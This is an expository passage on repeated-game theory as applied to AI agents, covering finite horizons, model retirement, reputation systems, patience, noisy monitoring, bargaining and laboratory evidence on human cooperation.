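For payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 and a p of 5 per cent, the formula from Kreps and colleagues rules out defection while more than 123 rounds remain, provided the players are in an equilibrium and no other equilibrium is better for both. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players would cooperate for at least the first 877. The formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a game of ten rounds, though Kreps and colleagues add that their limits are loose. They describe play near the end as very complex and don't work it out.

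Cooperation can last even when A knows that B is self-interested, as long as B isn't sure that A knows. B then keeps up the pretence in the hope of deceiving A, and A plays along because it profits too. Other doubts do less to sustain cooperation. If only one party suspects that the other simply enjoys mutual cooperation, permanent defection remains the only outcome. If both suspect this of each other, cooperation until the last few rounds is possible but not assured. Andreoni and Miller tested the original model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reported that it appears to predict well.

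### The endings that AI agents face

When a task consists of ten listed deliveries, both agents know which round is the last. Cooperation is most likely to unravel in this case, unless the agents expect further tasks together or leave a deposit until the end. Many tasks have no fixed length, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, so the agents don't know how many exchanges they will need. The chance of another round falls as they fix the faults, and cooperation depends on how low that chance gets before the work is done. If only agent A can see the list of remaining faults, agent B should expect A to take less care on the last batch but won't know which batch that is. Once the task is finished, a successor agent has nothing to inherit, although the agents' operators may go on dealing with each other.

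If an operator may close a session at any moment, neither agent knows when it will end, and that risk is part of δ. A limit on messages or running time that both agents can see creates a known last round. The same model may later start a new session with no memory of the deal, but the partner may still have a record and punish the new session for what the old one did. That threat deters the old session only if it cares how the new one fares. An agent trying to raise its operator's profit would care, but one that counts only its own session's score would treat its last message as the last round. Notes passed from one session to the next would let the new session inherit the agreement and any penalty the old one had earned.

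The retirement of a model raises the same question over a longer period. If the developer announces the date, both sides know when their dealings will end, so in theory cooperation can begin to unravel at the announcement. Without notice, they know only that their dealings could end at any time. Two agents that run on the same model may also be retired on the same day, leaving neither to reward or punish the other.

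Agents that retire at different times can do better. Benoit and Krishna's 1998 paper covers models by Crémer, Kandori and Smith in which every player has a limited life but the lives overlap. In the data and tests example, each agent serves for ten rounds, and every five rounds one of the two retires, alternating between A's side and B's. By custom, both cooperate, except that an agent in its last round may defect while its partner cooperates. If anyone breaks the custom, all agents, including successors, defect from then on.

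An agent with two rounds left gets 3 + 5 = 8 by following the custom and 5 + 1 = 6 by cheating. Its partner gets 0 in the retiring agent's last round, but then has five more rounds worth 4 × 3 + 5 = 17. If the partner refused to accept the 0, it would get 1 in that round and 1 in each of the next five, a total of 6. An agent that follows the custom for its whole career gets 29, compared with 10 under constant defection. The custom can work even when retirement dates are public, but each successor must learn what happened before it arrived and be willing to punish cheating against its predecessor.

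A successor with different goals may not be willing to keep cooperating. Affonso compared 25 language models on 38 games and found large changes between generations from the same developer. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. It rose from 8.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Model size accounts for some of this, since GPT-5.4, which is larger than GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. But a partner still can't assume that an upgraded agent will behave like the one it replaces.

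If both sides know the replacement date and expect the successor to defect whatever happens, the agreement unravels backward from that date, as it would from a last round, even though trading continues. If the partner thinks the successor might cooperate and punish defection, it can reconsider whether to cooperate with the new agent. With ten rounds ahead, a chance of about 5 per cent that the successor will behave this way makes a cooperative opening worth trying. The outgoing agent is harder to restrain, because it may not care about the earnings of a successor with different goals. Its operator could write the agreement into the successor's instructions, but the partner would then have to trust the operator as well as the agent.

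## How reputation works when partners change

In the agreements described so far, the injured party punishes the cheat, which it can do only if the two deal again. An AI agent that buys from thousands of sellers may never meet the same one twice. To be treated honestly, it needs other agents to punish sellers who cheat it, and sellers must expect that punishment. The discount factor δ now applies to the next round with any partner, so it can be high even if the same two agents will never meet again.

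### Favours between strangers

Theorists often study this problem with the donation game. Agents pair up at random each round, and one agent in each pair, the donor, can give up c to provide the other, the recipient, with a larger benefit b. For example, the donor might use computing time worth 2 to fix a fault in the recipient's code, and the fix might be worth 5 to the recipient. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, each agent alternates between the two roles and no pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favour. Cooperation has to come from indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others.

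Suppose everyone sees every donor's choice. Donors help as long as nobody has ever refused, and after one refusal nobody helps again. A donor that follows this rule pays c today, receives b tomorrow, pays c the day after, and so on. The total is worth

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²).

A donor that refuses saves c today but gets 0 from then on, because nobody will help it and it has no reason to help anyone else. Helping is at least as good if δb ≥ c, so cooperation can hold when δ is at least c/b, which is 2/5 for the code repairs.

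If only the two parties see what the donor did, cooperation fails at every δ, because whatever today's donor does, tomorrow's donor will treat it the same way. This proof assumes that no agent's behaviour depends on how strangers treated it earlier. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, reach the same result with infinitely many traders, matched so that nothing a trader does can affect its future partners, even indirectly. In a community of limited size, a trader's conduct can affect how others later treat it.

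### Spreading distrust without records

In Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), a community can sustain cooperation even though each agent knows only its own experience. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone. Its later partners then do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the agent that defected first.

Suppose four agents play the game with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, with new random pairs every round. If A cheats B, both defect in the next round. There is a 1/3 chance that they meet each other again, which delays the spread of defection by a round. Otherwise each meets one of the other two, and from then on all four defect. A's total payoff from cheating is no higher than from cooperating if δ is at least about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair. The agents with δ = 0.594 could therefore cooperate as a pair but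 not in this group, because A may get to cheat a second partner who is still cooperating.

The victim must also be willing to spread the distrust by defecting. Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains that an agent that has just been cheated may believe that only one other agent is defecting. If it kept cooperating, it would slow the collapse and keep more of its future partners cooperative. In the group of four, B still does better by defecting, whatever δ is. In a large community, Kandori's result requires a very large loss from cooperating with a defector, and the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows. Very patient victims are the most tempted to keep cooperating, because they care most about preserving cooperation in the community.

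Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) solves this by making the punishment milder. After each round, all agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough they forgive everything and cooperate again. The chance of forgiveness is just low enough to deter a first cheat. A victim then prefers to defect, because once distrust has started to spread, one more distrustful agent matters less. If the four agents have a δ of 0.9, this chance is about 24 per cent a round, and distrust lasts about three rounds on average.

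Very patient agents can do without the random number by dividing their dealings into separate games. If the rule works at a δ of about 0.7, agents with a daily δ of 0.99 could rotate through 35 games, playing each one every 35th day. Cheating on day 1 would then have no consequences until day 36, so the effective δ within each game would be 0.99³⁵, or about 0.70.

Ellison's equilibrium with forgiveness survives occasional mistakes if they are rare enough. But according to *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), the same game sustains no cooperation if the community is so large that somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Agents that always defect are a separate problem. Pei notes that after an amnesty, an agent that has met several defectors may believe that many of them will always defect and see no point in cooperating again. Contagion is therefore a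 poor basis for agreements in a marketplace with thousands of AI agents, some of them faulty or hostile.

Spreading distrust also works less well when only one side can cheat. In the forecast trade, a buyer who receives one careless forecast gains nothing by refusing to deal with other sellers, so it won't spread the distrust. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, showed that large communities of patient agents can still cooperate. In Pei's version, sellers work carefully for a long initial phase, carelessly for a shorter phase that everyone expects, and then carefully again. A buyer who was cheated in the initial phase waits until the careless phase to stop buying. It loses nothing by refusing then, and it believes that many other buyers have also been cheated.

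### A record-keeper that cannot compel anyone

Traders can look up a partner's record instead of waiting for distrust to spread. Milgrom and colleagues first consider a community in which everyone is well informed. A trader that cheats must cooperate with its next partner while that partner defects, and then it is back in good standing. A trader that fails to punish a cheater can be punished itself. The penance is the same one-round penance as in the exchange of data for tests, except that a stranger carries out the punishment, and it again needs a δ of at least 2/3. So if information is good enough, it doesn't matter who punishes the cheater.

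Keeping everyone informed is expensive in a large community, so Milgrom and colleagues add a record-keeper to their model, based on the private judges who settled merchants' disputes in medieval Europe. It cannot seize anything, so agreements are still self-enforcing. Before trading, each party can pay to check whether the other has any unpaid judgments. A party that made this check and was then cheated can pay to file a complaint. If the complaint is valid, the record-keeper orders the cheat to pay damages. If the cheat refuses, the refusal goes on record, and traders then defect against the cheat.

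Suppose a check costs 0.5 in the 3, 5, 1, 0 game. An honest trader in good standing makes 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 a round, and a trader with an unpaid judgment makes 1, so good standing is worth 1.5 a round. Damages must cost the cheat at least 2, the gain from cheating. The cheat will pay them if 1.5 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Discretionary payments have the same limit, except that here the cheat stands to lose good standing in the whole community instead of one relationship. Damages must also exceed the cost of the complaint, or victims won't file.

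The system can work even when costs are high. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, it works at a δ of 0.9 even though cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, a check costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, filing a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages are lost in the transfer.

The damages matter because victims otherwise have little reason to report. In Zhu and colleagues' model of gossip, where recipients tell everyone what donors did, a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so it gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth. Reporting can also provoke retaliation. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when it was deserved, apparently because users feared getting some in return. The record-keeper also needs a reason to be honest, since it could demand bribes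 from honest traders by threatening to spoil their records. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats of this kind because the record-keeper has a valuable judging business to protect. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reject the historical claim that private judges replaced public authorities at the Champagne fairs, but that doesn't affect the logic of the model.

### Telling a punisher from a cheat

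A record of who defected also needs to include why. Image scoring, the simplest scoring rule for indirect reciprocity, rates agents only by their own past actions, counting help as good and refusal as bad. A donor that refuses to help a known cheat therefore gets the same mark as the cheat.

In the code-repair example at a δ of 0.9, a donor with a clean record can expect future dealings worth about 13, even after deducting today's repair. If refusing a cheat would put the donor on the blacklist for good, the donor would do better to help. The cheat can expect this, so the threat of refusal doesn't deter it. Zhu and colleagues overlook this case in their proof for gossip. Under their rule, donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported for defecting, and recipients report every refusal, so a donor that punishes is blacklisted too.

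The remedy is a rule that judges a refusal by the recipient's record. If refusing a blacklisted agent leaves the donor's record clean, the donor saves 2 and can still receive help later, so it will punish. The threshold for cooperation remains c/b. Friedman and Resnick's rule likewise keeps an agent in good standing after a defection that the rule called for. Agents don't need to study a partner's whole history, because Kandori showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation or licence, that others update systematically.

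Researchers disagree about how much detail the records should contain. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that simple rules based on the partner's own actions describe human behaviour better, though it also argues that information about the partner's past partners helps to deal with agents that cooperate with everyone, including cheats. Such agents leave the burden of punishing cheats to others, and a community full of them has no defence against a cheat. But more detailed records give agents more to lie about, since a cheat can claim that its victim deserved it.

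### When a cheat can change its name

All of these systems assume that a cheat keeps its name. Suppose the community trusts newcomers, and a cheat can return as one for a fee F. In the 3, 5, 1, 0 game it gains 2 by cheating today, pays F tomorrow and then cooperates like everyone else. It is deterred only if

δF ≥ 2.

If the fee F for a new name is below 2, no amount of patience is enough to prevent cheating. If names are free, even an agent with a δ of 0.999 will cheat and change its name every round. The fee must be at least 2.22 when δ is 0.9, and at least 3.37 when δ is 0.594.

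The fee must not be so high that it keeps honest agents out. Joining earns an honest agent 2 more per round than the fallback of 1, so it will pay at most 2/(1 − δ). A suitable fee exists only if 2/δ is no more than 2/(1 − δ), which again requires δ to be at least 1/2. One fee may not suit a mixed population. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, poor players value money a hundred times as much as rich ones, and any fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating keeps the poor out. Sharing the fees among existing members would return the money, but it would also give members a reason to stay after they have lost interest.

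A community can treat newcomers badly at first instead of charging them an entry fee. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. In their model, veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who must cooperate anyway. If a newcomer in the 3, 5, 1, 0 game gets 0 instead of 3 in its first round, it loses 3, which is enough to deter cheating when δ is at least 2/3.

Honest newcomers must accept these dues too. A community could in principle trust newcomers until someone misbehaves and then punish everybody, but a single mistake would destroy cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better than dues when agents can freely take new names, the population is large and agents occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction α of members leaves each round, the best achievable share of full cooperation is about 1 − α/(2 − α). That is 99.5 per cent if members stay for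 100 rounds on average, but about 86 per cent if they stay for four.

Their preferred solution is an identifier that a person can obtain only once in each community. An intermediary checks that the applicant hasn't had one before and signs the new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other members can verify the identifier without learning whose it is, and they defect against anyone who doesn't have one. This achieves nearly full cooperation without excluding the poor. But the intermediary must be able to tell one applicant from another, which is difficult when the applicants are software that anyone can copy.

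### Who carries an AI agent's reputation

A reputation deters cheating if it predicts how its holder will behave and if losing it hurts whoever decides whether to cheat. A record under a person's name can meet both conditions because the same person decides, acts and bears the loss. An AI agent's behavior depends on the running instance, the model, the operator that deploys it and the developer that trained it, and a record could be attached to any of them.

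The running instance is the weakest choice. It may exist for a single task, so it builds up little history, and an operator can start another under a new name for almost nothing, which puts F close to zero.

A model's record covers all its copies, which makes it much more informative than the record of a single copy. If a model cheats in one deal out of 100, a partner that watches one copy for 20 deals has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it cheat. A thousand copies making 20 deals each would cheat about 200 times. Shared weights can also increase the losses that follow from cheating. Suppose 100 copies each play the 3, 5, 1, 0 game with a different partner, and all the partners defect for good if any copy cheats. A copy that cheats gains 2 once, and the group then loses 200 a round. That loss would deter the copy at almost any δ if it cared about the other copies' earnings or its operator's.

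This advantage disappears if the copies all cheat in the same round, since the group then gains 200 at once and the threshold returns to 1/2. Copies of one model may well reach the same decision when they face the same situation with the same instructions. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying an agent within and between firms could make its errors more correlated than people's errors. Blaming the model can also punish the wrong agents. Companies can fine-tune a model or give it hidden instructions, and anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, so two agents with the same model name may behave very differently.

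The operator usually has the strongest incentive to protect a record, since it chooses the model, writes the instructions and loses the trade if partners leave. A company's name is also harder to replace than an agent's. But the operator can change the model behind the agent without telling anyone. Affonso found large differences between generations of models, so a good record earned with one version may be a poor guide to how the next will behave. The cryptographic keys in Friedman and Resnick's scheme wouldn't reveal the change, because a signature identifies the key's holder, not the model using it. Partners that know this should give an old record less weight unless it names the model version and they can verify it.

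The developer's name lasts longest, but the developer doesn't take part in most deals and may not know about them. Its record is most useful for judging traits that appear across many operators, such as a model's tendency to defect in the last round. A practical system might therefore hold the operator responsible for broken agreements and keep separate statistics for each model version.

Hadfield and Koh wrote in December 2025 that registration systems for AI agents were still missing. Registering each agent under a person or firm would give courts someone to hold liable, and it would also stop a cheat from getting a clean record just by renaming its agent. The cheat would have to set up a new firm, so F would be roughly the cost of doing that. Like the medieval record-keeper, the registry would not need any power to punish.

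A registry would also need rules on which records to erase. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should be blacklisted for good. They note that erasing old records could stop everyone from crowding towards the few agents with long, favourable histories. They also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records. According to Friedman and Resnick, work by Tadelis shows that the chance to sell a good name can keep its owner honest until it leaves the market, which would help with agents close to retirement. But for the buyer's partners, a sold name has the same problem as a silent model update, because the agent now using the record didn't earn it.

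Agents may also be able to delete or forge their own records. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Pei of communities where players can do this. In the model, cooperation always breaks down if players are long-lived, but it can sometimes survive if they live for a medium length of time.

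## What greater patience and faster dealings change

An AI agent might run for decades, barely discount the future and deal with the same partners thousands of times a day. The formulas so far suggest that such an agent would keep almost any promise, since the limits on what parties can promise rise with the discount factor δ. That conclusion holds when a cheat can gain only once, but it can fail when the gain lasts, when agents can't see each other's conduct clearly, or when they haven't yet settled the terms.

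### A temptation that comes once

Let G be what a party gains once by breaking an agreement, and v what it then loses in every later round. The party keeps its word if

G ≤ δv / (1 − δ).

In the exchange of data for tests, G and v are both 2. As with bonuses, the right-hand side grows without bound as δ approaches 1, so enough patience outweighs any one-off temptation.

Dealing more often also raises δ, because less time passes between rounds. An agent that discounts by 5 per cent a year has these discount factors per round:

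| Rounds | δ per round | Largest G deterred, in multiples of v |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.952 | 20 |
| Weekly | 0.9991 | 1,065 |
| Daily | 0.9999 | 7,480 |
| Hourly | 0.999994 | 179,500 |

The last column exaggerates the benefit if the agents only cut the same trade into smaller pieces. A relationship worth 2 a day is worth 730 a year, and its present value is about 15,000 whether the agents count in days or years. The benefit comes from reducing the temptation to cheat, since a cheat can collect 730 before a partner that checks once a year responds, but only 2 if the partner checks daily.

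Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, combines patience and speed in one condition for states that must enforce a treaty on each other. The discount rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect and answer a breach must stay below a number that depends only on the payoffs, so halving the delay has the same effect as halving the discount rate. For the exchange of data for tests, that number is ln 2, or about 0.69. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the agents could cooperate even if each breach took nearly 14 years to detect and answer.

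*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares the effects of lowering the interest rate, shortening the periods between decisions and speeding up reporting. It finds all three equivalent under perfect monitoring, where each party can see exactly what the other did.

### A gain that lasts

Some breaches keep paying. Suppose that during the exchange A can copy the program that B uses to write tests, and that the copy earns A an extra g every day from then on. B finds out and stops trading, so A falls back to 1 a day plus g. The gain is now worth g/(1 − δ) and the lost trade δv/(1 − δ). Both sides have the same denominator, so it cancels, and A keeps its word only if

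g ≤ δv.

With v at 2, a copy worth 1.5 a day tempts A only if δ is below 0.75. A copy worth 2.5 a day tempts A at every δ, because A then earns 3.5 a day without B, compared with 3 a day with B. Greater patience cannot help here, because it makes A give more weight to the future, when A would earn more by having breached.

The same problem weakens one-off penalties. Suppose A would also forfeit a deposit of 100 for copying the program worth 2.5 a day. At a δ of 0.99, the breach is worth 52 before the penalty, so the deposit deters it. At 0.999, the breach is worth 502, so A would copy the program and lose the deposit. A court that could impose only a fixed fine would have the same problem with a very patient agent.

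Gains that grow over time threaten the agreement even more. The copied program might earn only 0.1 on the first day, but A could reinvest the proceeds so that the gain grew by 5 per cent a day. At a δ of 0.9, the breach would then be worth less than 2, against a loss of 18, so the agreement would hold. At 0.95, the breach would be worth 40, against a loss of 38, so greater patience would make the agreement fail.

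Economists who study war have made the same argument. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* describes rivals for whom doing better today also means doing better tomorrow. They have short-run reasons to settle, but settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage, so war becomes more likely the more the future matters. A winner may also save permanently on the weapons or lawyers that an uneasy peace requires. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) make the same prediction in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* for parties that cannot write complete contracts, and report that a laboratory experiment confirmed it.

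To deter a lasting gain, partners have to raise v or lower g. They can raise v by pooling agreements or sharing records, so that a cheat loses all its partners at once. If A had three partners worth 2 a day each and would lose all three by copying one program, v would be 6, and a gain of 2.5 a day would tempt it only when δ was below about 0.42. But v has a limit, since nobody can take more from a cheat than the difference between what it gets from its agreements and the worst payoff that others can hold it to. A breach that cripples the victim lowers this limit, because the victim can then do little in return. Lowering g is often simpler. For example, B could run the program on its own machines and send A only the results.

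Whether patience protects an agreement depends on whether the gain from a breach is one-off or lasting. Patient agents should resist the one-off gains from doing careless work or withholding a bonus. The gains from stealing methods, capturing customers or seizing computing power can last, so patience may not prevent those breaches. States face the same comparison when an attack could settle a dispute for good.

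### Caring about the future without being there

Fearon notes that a threat of retaliation works only if the parties care enough about later payoffs and think later dealings are likely. The discount factor δ is the product of patience and the probability of later dealings, so δ alone doesn't show how differently the two can change.

If the agent that discounts by 5 per cent a year and deals daily also faces a 1 per cent chance each day that the dealings will end, the largest one-off temptation it resists drops from 7,480 times v to about 98 times v. Removing the discount would raise that only to 99 times v, while halving the chance of an ending would roughly double it, to 194 times v.

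With lasting gains the two can even work against each other. A copied program goes on earning money for A's operator after the project with B has closed, but B's punishment stops when the dealings do. If A cares about its operator's earnings, it counts the gain for ever and the punishment only for as long as the dealings would have lasted. Writing β for A's patience alone and s for the chance that dealings continue, A keeps its word if

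g / (1 − β) ≤ v × βs / (1 − βs).

The next table shows the largest lasting gain that this condition deters when v is 2.

| Patience (β) per day | Dealings never end | 1% chance a day that they end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.9999 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

In the last column, patience helps up to a β of about 0.9 and does harm beyond that. An agent with a β of 0.9999 would wreck a relationship worth 2 a day for a permanent gain of 0.03 a day. So an agent that cares a lot about the distant future, but expects its operator to retire it within months, may be a worse partner than one that cares little about anything beyond next week. If B could go on punishing A's successor, and A cared about that, the figures would move back towards those in the middle column.

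A long lifespan does not make an agent more likely to keep agreements if the agent values only its current session's score, so lifespan is weak evidence of whether it will keep them unless one also knows what it values.

### Quick reactions to unclear evidence

In the arithmetic so far, each agent sees exactly what the other did. Often it would see only a result that both influenced. Suppose the two agents now build a product together, and that 3, 5, 1 and 0 are their average earnings. Neither can inspect the other's work, so they see only whether the product fails a customer's check. This happens with probability p when both are careful and with a higher probability q when one is careless.

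Since they can't tell who was at fault, they punish a failure by both working carelessly for a while, which costs each of them D in today's terms. Cheating gains 2 and raises the chance of this punishment by q − p, so the punishment deters cheating only if (q − p)D is at least 2. But honest agents suffer it too, with probability p every round. That costs each at least 2p/(q − p) a round, leaving average earnings of at most

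3 − 2 / (q/p − 1).

If carelessness makes a failure four times as likely, each agent earns at most 2.33 a round. If it only doubles the chance, each earns at most 1, the same as with no agreement. δ does not appear in the formula, so no amount of patience removes the loss. Radner, Myerson and Maskin found a loss of this kind in 1986 in a partnership with two possible outcomes, success or failure. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) reports that even the best equilibria of that partnership fall short of full efficiency at every discount rate. But when the evidence is richer, so that a signal can occasionally be close to conclusive, patient agents can punish only in those rare cases and come near to full cooperation.

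Faster dealings can make things worse. Imagine that the agents learn about their work only through customers' commendations. These arrive about once a day on average when both agents are careful and once every five days when one is careless. The agents punish after any round without a commendation. If each fixes its level of care for a whole round, and both are patient, the most they can earn depends on how long the round is:

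| Length of round | No commendation, both careful | No commendation, one careless | Best average earnings per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 99% | 1 (no cooperation) |
| 1 day | 37% | 82% | 1.37 |
| 2 days | 14% | 67% | 2.49 |
| 4 days | 2% | 45% | 2.92 |

An hour without praise is normal however well the agents worked, so punishing it would mean punishing almost everyone almost all the time. Four days without praise is strong evidence of careless work. Sannikov and Skrzypacz credit Pearce and colleagues with discovering that frequent moves can reduce cooperation in this way. Agents that learn only from praise lose cooperation at high speed. Agents that learn from complaints can keep some of it, because a complaint that is four times as likely after careless work stays four times as likely however short the round.

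Sannikov and Skrzypacz found a more drastic result for two firms that sell the same product, choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on their total output and on random shocks. Collusion is impossible if the price information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can react to it quickly. This holds even in markets where one look at the price would show whether the firms were colluding. As the time between decisions shrinks, the firms have less information each time they decide whether to start a price war, and false alarms wipe out all the profit from colluding. Collusion works best at some intermediate speed, because a cheat can profit for too long if the firms react very slowly.

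The firms can't fix this by promising to review the figures only once a month, because each still sees the price in the meantime. If the first weeks go well, a firm expects to pass the review and starts to overproduce. If they go badly, it expects its rival to cut output to avoid a price war, so it has less reason to hold back its own output. Fines don't help either, because a single price reflects both firms' output, so a payment that gives one firm the right incentive distorts the other's.

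The companies that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid, went through something like this. They first agreed on a target price. When the price fell, European executives blamed the American firm ADM, which was in fact overproducing, though they couldn't prove it from the price alone. The cartel then replaced this shared, continuous signal with individual, monthly ones. A trade association collected each company's output every month, and any company that had sold more than its allotment had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs.

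The theory also covers lawful teamwork. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that partners whose results depend on their combined effort generally can't sustain any extra effort if they watch the results continuously and react at once. AI agents on a joint task could easily have this problem. They could avoid it by fixing their effort in advance for a period long enough to judge, or by keeping separate records of each agent's work. If those records show exactly who did what, the agents can deal as fast as they like.

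Evidence from people partly fits the theory. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had laboratory subjects play repeated output games with noisy price information and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Being able to react quickly did not help them collude, although it does when players see each other's choices clearly.

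### More agreements to argue over

Greater patience makes more agreements possible but doesn't determine which one the agents reach. In the exchange of data for tests, the agents could agree to an even deal or to one of two lopsided deals, in which one agent defects every third day with the other's consent. Under grim trigger, the even deal holds once δ reaches 0.5, and the lopsided ones once it reaches about 0.74. If the agents consider only these three deals, then at a δ of 0.6 only the even one holds, so they have nothing to bargain over. At 0.9 all three hold, and each agent can hold out for the deal that favours it, which pays it about 1.67 a day more than the deal that favours its partner. As patience increases further, the range of deals that hold widens towards everything the folk theorem allows, and Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this is true without exception in two-player games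 with clear monitoring.

Fearon argues that cooperation between states begins with bargaining over which treaty to have, and only afterwards becomes an enforcement problem like the prisoner's dilemma. His model has two states and two possible treaties. Each state prefers a different treaty, and both prefer either to none. Each holds out, although the delay harms both, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the treaty they chose.

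If the states are too impatient to enforce either treaty, they have no reason to bargain seriously. If they can enforce only one, they have nothing to bargain over. Haggling starts when they can enforce both, and more patience lengthens it, because the better treaty is then worth more over time and giving in tomorrow is only slightly worse than giving in today. In one of Fearon's examples, two states that discount by 10 per cent a year take a year on average to agree in the slowest equilibrium. By the same formula, they would take two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent. When each state is unsure how badly the other needs a treaty, delay is also a sign of a strong bargaining position. In another of his examples with this uncertainty, the average wait is about 1/r years, where r is the annual discount rate, or some 20 years at 5 per cent.

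Exchanging messages faster would not shorten these delays, since their length depends on how much the parties lose by waiting. But patient parties also mind waiting less. In the first example, the expected delay reduces the treaty's value to the states by about 9 per cent at every discount rate, because the wait lengthens in proportion to the states' patience. The longer wait is mainly a problem for others who need the treaty sooner, such as the agents' operators.

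In Fearon's model, if the gains from cooperating will disappear at a certain date, the nearer that date, the shorter the standoff over terms. AI agents on a two-week project should therefore spend less time bargaining than agents founding a permanent partnership, although a known last day creates a risk that cooperation will unravel.

The weakest assumption in the model, as Fearon says, is that only two treaties are possible. In standard bargaining theory, parties that can propose any division and know each other's position agree at once, however patient they are. When they don't know each other's position, some equilibria have long delays and others have hardly any, and theorists have no general way to choose between them. AI agents could split most differences finely, which should help, but they would often still have private information about their other offers, and so a reason to hold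 out.

His argument also implies that studies of actual negotiations will find plenty of hard bargaining and little fear of cheating, because parties rarely negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to collapse. We can therefore learn little from these studies about how often cheating would have been a problem in the deals nobody attempted.

### Partners with different patience

The two agents in an exchange may have different discount factors, for instance because their operators borrow at different interest rates or set them different goals. If the agents can't pay each other, each one's δ has to meet the threshold, so a patient agent can't make up for an impatient partner. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with pricing agents in which pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one cut the rise in prices above the competitive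 level from 22 to 10 per cent.

Players with different discount factors can also both gain by shifting payoffs across time, which lets them reach outcomes that equally patient players could not (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999, *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*). Suppose A has a δ of 0.99 and B a δ of 0.9. Cooperating every day is worth 300 to A and 30 to B. If instead B defects against a cooperating A for nine days, and A defects against a cooperating B every day after that, the plan is worth about 457 to A and 30.6 to B, so both prefer it at the outset.

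The plan breaks down on the tenth day, because B has already had its good days and would now get 0 a day for ever, when it could get 1 by defecting. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that many plans of this kind are unsustainable however patient the players are, even though each player would do better under the whole plan than on its own. A milder version holds, in which B defects for the first four days and the two then repeat a three-day cycle, both cooperating for two days and A alone defecting on the third. This is worth about 352 to A and 31 to B, and B averages 2 a day in the later phase, which is enough to keep it from leaving. Fujishige and Chen (2013) add that a longer horizon generally widens the range of payoffs that unequally patient players can reach, because they have more room to trade across time.

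A difference in patience may also help agents choose among the many deals that patience makes possible. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* reports a laboratory study of people playing games in which each player preferred a different way of coordinating. Even small differences in how much the players discounted later payoffs significantly reduced coordination failures, because the players had an obvious order to follow, in which the less patient one got the better payoff first.

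## Evidence from people who deal without courts

Economists can't observe the discount factor δ in most real relationships, because nobody records how likely two traders think they are to deal again. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set it. Two subjects play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after every round a random draw decides whether the game continues. If the probability of continuing is 0.75, a subject who cares only about average earnings has a δ of 0.75. When the game ends, each subject starts a new one with a new partner.

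Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, used this method to separate the prospect of another round from the mere length of a game. Some games ended at random, while others had a known length equal to the average length of the random ones. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, give the share of cooperative choices:

| Average number of rounds | Random ending | Known ending |
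|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

People cooperated more when another round was always possible, as the theory predicts. But they cooperated more often than the theory allows when they knew which round was last, and less often than the maximum it allows when they didn't.

### Why meeting the threshold is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They found that cooperation rises with δ and that the effect grows with experience. The table gives their estimates of how often subjects cooperate in the first round when the payoffs are equivalent to 3, 4, 1 and 0. These payoffs make cheating slightly less tempting than in the exchange of data for tests.

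| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In their first game, people barely responded to δ. By the fifteenth, δ made a difference of about 60 percentage points, although fewer than half the subjects played that many games. Most subjects were in experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped run, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

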